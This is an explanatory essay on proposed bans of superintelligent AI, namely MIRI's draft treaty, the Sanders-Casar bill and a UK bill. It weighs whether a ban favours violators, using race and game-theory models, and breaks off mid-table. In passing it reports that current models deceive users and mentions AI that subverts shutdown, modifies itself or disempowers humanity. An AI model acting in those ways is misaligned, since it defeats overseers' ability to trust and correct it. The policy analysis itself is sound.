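# Would Banning AI Development Work, and Would a Ban Favour Those Who Break It?

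## What would a ban on AI development forbid, and who wants one?

A ban on AI development is a law or treaty that forbids building a certain class of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most current proposals aim at artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Supporters fear that nobody could control such a system and that it might kill or permanently disempower humanity. Opponents doubt the danger or think a ban would be too costly or impractical. Their oldest objection is that a ban stops only those who obey it, so the technology goes first to whoever cheats. The strength of that objection depends on what the ban forbids, because evading a rule against large computing clusters is quite different from evading a rule against certain kinds of research.

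### What goes into a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Developers set up a network whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, rather than programming it line by line. An automated process called training then adjusts the weights until the network does well on a huge body of examples. Running the finished model is called inference. A modern model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.

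Training a model requires specialised chips, algorithms (the methods of learning) and data (the text, code, images and other material the model learns from). The chips come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

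Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token (a word or a piece of one). Two of the six run the token through the network, and four work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

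People who draft limits on AI like to base them on compute because large amounts of it are hard to hide. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email. But a fixed compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

### Bans, pauses and licences

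A ban lasts until someone repeals it. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. A licensing regime lets development continue as long as the developer meets conditions that an authority sets.

People use "ban" and "pause" loosely in public debate. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, along with strong public support. A prohibition that ends when those conditions are met is a pause, though it would last as long as any ban if scientists never agreed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the statement in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

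The Statement is little more than a sentence long and contains no threshold, authority or penalty, so readers have had to work out for themselves what the law would say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) read it to mean that, under anything like present conditions, the law should not allow any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. He added that the Statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. On their own view, then, a reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development in the meantime. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it depends on their forecast. Anyone who thinks superintelligence may be close should expect the same rule to stop the leading companies now.

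### The MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much more detailed text, a draft treaty between the United States and China that other states would later join. Article I forbids the parties to develop or deploy ASI, or to let anyone within their jurisdiction work towards it. Most of the other articles turn this ban into limits that an inspector could check.

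The main limits concern training. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report its code, data and estimated compute to a new international authority, the Coalition Technical Body, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The authority then monitors the run and can halt it. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has a stricter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, presumably because most of the work is already done.

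Owners must also move any chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and real runs get perhaps half of that. At that rate, a lab with 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where training starts to require approval, and about four years to reach 10^24, where it is forbidden.

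Algorithmic progress would soon make compute limits alone ineffective, so the draft also restricts research. The restricted areas include training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips, ways of making those chips, and training methods that would sharply raise capability or cut the compute required. The authority could supervise such research or forbid it.

People could still use existing AI, and the draft explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The authority could also approve specialised training runs for safety or medical purposes.

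Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until developers can build ASI safely, potentially decades. The treaty has no expiry date, but the parties would review it every three years, and a state could leave on twelve months' notice. Legally it is a ban, even if its purpose is to buy time. Its drafters concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but they defend this one because they consider ASI uniquely dangerous. They also list its drawbacks: it would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, cause losses to industry and financial markets, put sensitive information at risk during inspections, and create some new openings for authoritarian abuse. As a last resort, the treaty would allow targeted cyber or military action against a project. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

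### The American and British bills

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They released the full bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

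Their bill combines a ban, a pause and a licensing regime, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy ASI. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department. A separate clause, which has drawn the sharpest criticism, would forbid systems that show certain "precursor" traits of superintelligence.

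Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term that the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors want other countries to act eventually too, so the new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline by Sanders and Casar, adds export controls as a tool.

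The compute limits in the bill and in the MIRI draft sit a factor of ten apart.

| Training compute | MIRI draft treaty | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Outside the pause |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring; no post-training above 10^23 | Outside the pause |
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden | Outside the pause |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden | Paused, then legal with a charter |

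Two well-known models from 2025 fall between the two compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale. The American pause's compute threshold would not cover such a model, though the clause on precursor traits might.

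Sanders's main argument, as he told reporters, is that if company leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports that he fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. Casar objects to self-regulation, saying that in no other industry do companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk. Some of the industry's staff agree with the sponsors. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes supporting statements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most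 likely outcome" of the present course.

According to the same report, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Some people who want strong regulation do not support the bill either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may prove necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the plan on the day it was announced because the ban would be permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable,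 verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, reject a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Bill on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Bills introduced this way seldom become law without government support. His bill would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of ASI systems. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories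 came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

None of these proposals would ban AI altogether, and almost nobody is asking for that, but people often think they would. When Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a widely read post on X said that "all AI development in the United States" would stop. Marcus reproduced the post at the top of his criticism. Casar has since said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI.

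### How to define the forbidden thing

Sobel's bill and the core of the American one forbid an outcome, superintelligence. But developers and courts need to know whether a system falls under the law before it exists, or at least before it does harm. The American bill counts a system as ASI if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Evaluators could apply the performance test to a finished model, though they would argue over which tasks to count. Nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could destroy humanity. A company starting a training run can't use either test to find out whether the resulting model will be legal.

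Small changes in wording can also greatly change what a ban covers. The outline by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and even systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching human performance is roughly what people in the field mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a milestone short of ASI. Axios noted that on the day the sponsors announced their plan, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Astra might therefore have been illegal under the outline's definition. It is less likely to be covered by the bill's definition, which requires a system to do better than humans.

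A limit on inputs avoids this guesswork, since a developer can calculate the compute of a training run before starting it. But compute measures a project's size, not its danger. A very large model of proteins or the weather could cross a threshold without threatening anyone, which is why the MIRI draft needs its exemptions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low and accept that it will also catch harmless work.

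Fixed compute limits also become outdated, because models trained just under them become more capable every year as methods improve. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. MIRI would let the Coalition Technical Body revise the thresholds, and in an emergency its head could change them for up to thirty days before the governing council has to approve. That is quick for a treaty, but a state would be agreeing to a limit without knowing what it will be in five years.

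Even the MIRI draft relies on some judgements about outcomes. Its research limits cover training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", so an official has to guess where a line of research leads before anyone has followed it. A related draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a legal presumption to link limits on inputs to a ban on an outcome. Its Article II defines ASI as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at creating ASI. An inspector would have to show only that someone broke the limits, not what the system might have become. But the same presumption would apply to a chemist who carelessly exceeded the chip limit and to a company racing to build superintelligence.

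Sanders and Casar's bill uses a third method in its clause on precursors. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Traits like these improve on both other kinds of definition because an evaluator can look for them in a model that exists today, and they are more closely related to danger than a count of operations is.

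Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that this clause would outlaw AI that people already use. Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of the traits, and deployment inside a company counts. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

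The bill's wording, as he quotes it, mostly supports his argument. A defence lawyer could argue that to "automate" the process of research means to do all of it, not just help with parts. But the clause also covers systems that greatly accelerate research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen leaves open whether a doubling counts as "greatly". Evidence of deception also supports his argument, since Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. His argument is strong for the leading companies' general-purpose models but weak for an ordinary program that reads X-rays, so Casar could also be right that the bill spares some AI.

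The sponsors may not regard this reach as a mistake, since they think today's frontier systems are already out of hand. But it fits poorly with the rest of their plan, in which companies return to work under charters once the new department has written its rules. If the leading models all have a forbidden trait, few companies could qualify. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to let companies keep their models after removing the traits, since the outline has the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Companies would need to know how to remove the traits, however, and they have not yet managed this for deception, at least.

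In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would forbid only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill and is not defined.

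## Why might a ban favour those who break it?

A clear definition of what developers may not build does not stop them from building it anyway. People raised this objection decades before a bill on superintelligence reached any legislature, and the early versions differ from today's in ways that still matter.

### From Vinge to Amodei

In March 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he expected machines more intelligent than people to arrive between 2005 and 2030. In his paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he thought nobody could prevent this, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge spent only a few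 sentences on the point, and left open whether the "someone else" would be any worse than the people who obeyed the ban.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the other side in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired magazine. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves uncontrollably, and he called for "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous technologies. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Joy argued that inventing such weapons takes an enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists can then copy them easily. On this view the pioneer creates the danger, because the cheats could not have invented the weapons themselves. Joy thought checking compliance would be difficult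 but possible, given inspections on an unprecedented scale and engineers willing to report their employers.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. Kurzweil (2000) shared many of Joy's fears but argued that abandoning whole fields would only drive them underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment, so he and Joy disagreed mainly about how much to give up. A ban on superintelligence that spares medical AI looks fairly fine-grained, but the MIRI draft's limits on chip design and training methods are closer to what Kurzweil opposed.

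John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the argument to AI and to rival states in *Accelerating AI* (2010). If the United States gave up AI, he wrote, rogue nations would have more reason to develop it. He argued that a worldwide treaty would fail because nobody could verify it, since there are many routes to advanced AI and a researcher can work "in a garage". Frontier training now takes so many chips that this premise is out of date, although better algorithms could make it true again. McGinnis wanted the government to fund "friendly" AI instead, in the hope that its head start would help to contain less friendly kinds. He also thought the fear of uncontrollable machines was exaggerated, so he assumed that a country that won the race would be able to use what it had built.

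Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, does take that fear seriously. He read Joy's essay when it came out and says it had a profound impact on him, though he too rejects broad relinquishment. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that a company that held back would barely delay it, because its competitors would soon get there themselves. Even if the democracies halted all their companies, he expects authoritarian countries to carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a deal that would persuade them to stop. He would rather deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give the democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build AI more carefully.

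Anthropic would have to stop much of its work under a ban, so Amodei is hardly neutral. There is also some tension in his position, because if chip controls can hold back a large, determined state for several years, a treaty could use the same supply chain for enforcement. Amodei could answer that a ban might need to hold for decades, and that he expects the countries shut out to build their own chips eventually. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he allows that governments may need much stricter rules if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon.

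Together these writers make four claims: that the reward for being first grows as others stop, that the people who break a ban are the wrong people to be developing AI, that secret work escapes scrutiny, and that those who comply lose the knowledge they need to defend themselves. Each claim has its own assumptions, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

### A bigger prize for the last one running

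Suppose five equally capable developers are racing for a prize that only the first to finish can win. Each has a one-in-five chance. If four obey a ban, the fifth will win as long as it can finish, and it can expect to keep its lead for longer. The prize could be very large. Amodei suggests that a nation with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. His comparison is a guess, because nobody has built the technology yet, but governments may well act on such guesses.

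The prize grows in this way only if the violator can finish without the others' help. Joy's account of biological weapons suggests that this may be hard, because stragglers rely partly on what the leaders discover. The violator also has to finish before anyone notices and responds, and control what it has built.

A ban also weakens one of the motives for racing, the fear that someone worse will get there first. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) says this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.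 If he had been able to check what the Germans were doing, he might have kept quiet.

Joy writes that some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, thought it should perhaps stop once Germany had surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, argued for continuing. Joy suspects the project really continued because of momentum, since the first test was close. AI companies have plenty of momentum too. A credible ban would make cheating both more profitable and less necessary, and which effect is stronger depends on what each country stands to gain or lose.

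### Who would go ahead anyway?

Kurzweil and McGinnis worried that terrorists and rogue states would ignore a ban that decent people obeyed. A ban can also favour people with bad judgement. Bostrom and colleagues, three philosophers then at Oxford, showed that this happens even if everyone means well, and they call the problem the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, each of N actors can launch a project that would affect everybody. The project has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each actor makes an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the project is in fact harmful, V* is negative, and an actor goes ahead by mistake whenever the error is larger than −V*. The chance of that is

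p = 1 − F(−V*),

where F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. All N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each actor has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a superintelligence project to be safe, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten actors, it is 65%. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the project goes ahead if the most optimistic actor judges it safe, however sensible the average estimate is. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

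The curse is at its worst when there is no ban and anyone may go ahead, though people sometimes use it to argue against bans because the most deluded actor will be the one that cheats. A ban with penalties makes each actor less likely to go ahead by mistake. Suppose that without a ban, each actor has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the project's true value is about 1.3 standard deviations below zero (a standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors). If the ban adds a penalty that each actor weighs as heavily as one more standard deviation, an actor has to overestimate the project's value by about 2.3 standard deviations before breaking the ban looks worthwhile. The chance of that is only about 1.1%.

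| Actors able to build it | Chance that at least one does, no penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

However, the actors who go ahead despite the penalty are worse judges. On the same assumptions, actors who proceed have overestimated the project by an average of 1.8 standard deviations when there is no penalty and 2.6 when there is one. A ban with real penalties would make the typical violator more reckless, much as Kurzweil feared, but there would be far fewer violators.

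Whether that trade is good depends on how much the builder's care matters. If anyone who builds superintelligence loses control of it, careful builders are as dangerous as careless ones, and only the number of builders matters. If a careful developer could build it safely, the objection is much stronger, because a ban might stop the careful developer who would have won the race and leave a reckless one to build it. This is close to Amodei's reason for wanting the democracies to stay ahead.

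These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Real governments read the same research and listen to many of the same experts, so their errors are not independent. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one went ahead would stay at 10% however many there were, but if one did, they all would. The model also assumes that everyone cares about the common good. A government that mainly wants an advantage over its rivals will accept more risk to everybody else, which raises p. The table also shows how much it helps to have fewer actors able to build the technology, which control over the chip supply might achieve.

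Bostrom and colleagues advise an actor about to go ahead alone to ask why nobody else has, and to be more cautious than its own estimate of the benefit suggests. In one version of their model, two actors do best if each acts only when the apparent benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations, and four do best with a threshold of one standard deviation. But a ban makes it harder to learn from others' restraint. A government tempted to cheat can tell itself that its rivals share its view of the risks and are holding back only for fear of punishment, or that they have already started in secret.

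The curse can also prevent a ban from being adopted. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any one member of a group can block something good, such as a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If ten states each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound treaty, it would fail 65% of the time. With only two founding members, as in the MIRI draft, it would fail 19% of the time.

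### Work out of sight

Kurzweil's warning about underground research, free of "ethics or regulation", assumes that the research would otherwise be done in the open. That is partly true for an American company. In his later essay, Amodei says that laws his company supported in California, New York and Illinois are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. A company that moved its work to a hidden site would escape these requirements. The ban would change much less for a military laboratory or an intelligence agency, because outsiders would see little of its work anyway.

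Secrecy also makes misjudgement more likely. Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, so that an over-optimistic actor has a chance to discover the mistake. The leaders of a covert project can't show their safety case to outside critics without revealing the project. They also have a reason to hurry, since the longer they take, the more likely it is that someone will find them or a member of staff will talk.

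Open competition puts pressure on developers to neglect safety, though. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. A lone violator whose rivals have really stopped doesn't face that pressure, and could in principle take its time if it was confident that nobody was looking. The loss of scrutiny is therefore a real drawback of driving a company to work in secret, but it is a weaker objection when the likely violator is a state, and McGinnis and Amodei are mostly concerned with states.

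### What those who comply would forget

The last worry is that people who obey a ban will fall behind in understanding the technology and be helpless when someone breaks the ban. Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, against which defenders built a kind of immune system. He put the damage from viruses at less than 0.1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks. McGinnis's hopes for friendly AI rest on a similar idea, and Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to develop AI-led cyberdefences and AI-powered drones.

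Joy objected to this kind of defence. He argued that developing a shield against self-replicating technologies would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The same problem arises with superintelligence. If the only defence against a rival's superintelligence is one of your own, preparing that defence means doing what the ban forbids.

How much a ban favours a violator depends largely on when the others find out. If they find out before the violator has finished building its AI, they can respond with sanctions, sabotage or an air strike, none of which requires a frontier model. Inspectors can also count chips without knowing the latest training methods. The MIRI draft's research limits demand more expertise, because someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar line of research is dangerous. Permitted work would preserve some of this expertise, but over several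 decades many of the people who had built frontier models would retire. The worry is much more serious if the others find out only after the violator has finished, provided that the violator can control what it has made.

### A prize that nobody can collect

Supporters of a ban often dispute that last assumption. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody is close to being able to make a superintelligence do what its operators intend, so a country that builds one will die along with everyone else. They say leaders who understood this would have nothing to gain by cheating and would want to help catch anyone who tried. Miotti (2026), writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argues that no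 country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building such a system.

If the premise is true, this is a very good reply, because a violator gains nothing from being the only one to build an AI that kills them. It also matters much less whether the violator is a scrupulous democracy or a reckless dictatorship, since neither would keep control of the AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with the example of North Korea, which defied international law to develop nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. The example doesn't quite fit, because North Korea held back only from using the weapons, whereas on their account building superintelligence is already the fatal step. A critic could just as well cite North Korea as a state that broke a prohibition and gained from it.

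The reply also applies only to the last stage of development. Vinge believed that nobody could reliably confine a superhuman machine and that human extinction was possible, but he still expected development to continue because each advance along the way has its own benefits. Current proposals would ban some of those intermediate advances too. A state that secretly trained a model with ten times the compute that the MIRI draft allows would be working at roughly the scale of GPT-4. Such a model would be useful and very unlikely to kill anyone, so the state would have good reason to cheat without being suicidal. The danger is that it would keep taking profitable steps without knowing which was the last safe one.

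Even for superintelligence itself, the reply deters only people who believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to try building it if a leader thinks AI has a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. At those odds, the gamble looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks human extinction is less than nineteen times as bad as the wealth and power are good. Most people would surely consider it far worse than that, but an ageing ruler who expects to lose power anyway might not.

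The people in charge show little sign of seeing the matter as Yudkowsky and Soares do. President Trump talks about superintelligence as a race to be won. Miotti notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but has also described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company above all. Amodei warns of the danger at length, but thinks there is now a good chance that work on steering and understanding AI will succeed in time. So people can take the risk seriously and still build AI. The technology itself would deter only leaders who think disaster is close to certain, or at least too likely to be worth any prize.

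The unilateralist's curse also applies to beliefs about the danger, which makes a ban harder to sustain. A ban that relied only on fear of superintelligence would need every government capable of building it to be convinced, and to stay convinced through changes of leader. A government that fully accepts the danger may still suspect that a rival does not, because it can't be sure what the rival believes.

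Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want monitoring and enforcement, with military force if necessary. They argue that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made it clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, even a ruler who thought them foolish would probably not want to test them. This is plausible if the ruler governs a small or medium-sized state, but much less so if the ruler governs the United States or China, because the coalition would then have lost one of its two strongest members and would have to threaten it.

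Progress in safety research would weaken the reply further. As researchers got closer to knowing how to build superintelligence safely, a violator would be more likely to keep control of it and so to benefit from it. A government that believed it had privately solved the problem could accept every warning about uncontrolled superintelligence and still break the ban.

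## When would a country rather keep a ban than break it?

A government that could build superintelligence despite a ban has to weigh the benefits against the danger and guess what its rivals will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, where each side's best move depends on what the other does. Researchers who have applied it to AI disagree mainly about which of two simple games best describes the rivals' situation.

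### Two dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs below to set out the usual case for racing before they argue against it. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
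|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. A treaty makes no difference by itself, because each country would break it even if certain that the other would comply.

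Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. If both countries hold back, or both race, neither can gain by changing its choice alone, so both outcomes are stable (Nash equilibria). Both countries prefer the outcome where both hold back, but each will race if it expects the other to.

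A country in this position doesn't need to be sure that its rival will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A would need more confidence if the gap between the good outcome and the bad ones were smaller.

A ban between countries in a prisoner's dilemma will hold only if somebody punishes cheating heavily enough to change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, it will hold if each country has reasonable evidence that the other is complying. People who say that a ban helps only the cheats are usually assuming a prisoner's dilemma.

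### A race that nobody can leave

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, and it gives teams no option to stop. In the model, n teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

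If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, every team settles on the safety level

s = μ / (e × n),

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose s = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

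Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities. For two bitter rivals, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. This complicates the case for openness, because a country in a trust dilemma needs to know whether its rival is racing, but learning exactly how far ahead or behind the rival is could make a race more dangerous.

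In this model, governments with the maximum enmity toward each other consider a rival's victory exactly as bad as a disaster. They therefore have no more reason to fear losing control of AI than to fear a rival winning. Later researchers changed this assumption.

### Does the danger change the game?

Katzke and Futerman adopt the premises of people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those premises, a state that saw a rival's project nearing completion would have reason to attack it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers if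 they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home.

These are good reasons to dislike a race, but they don't make it a trust dilemma, because a race can also be terrible for everyone in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country must also prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries have this preference largely by assuming that states want security rather than conquest, since a country that is already safe gains little by dominating the others. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake might prefer to race alone.

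Even a government that wants only to survive may decide to race. In one example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to humanity. A ban that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even though China might still cheat.

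Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma over artificial general intelligence and turn it into a trust dilemma in three steps.

| Payoff to a country that... | Usual case for racing | Adding the risks | Doubting the prize | Adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
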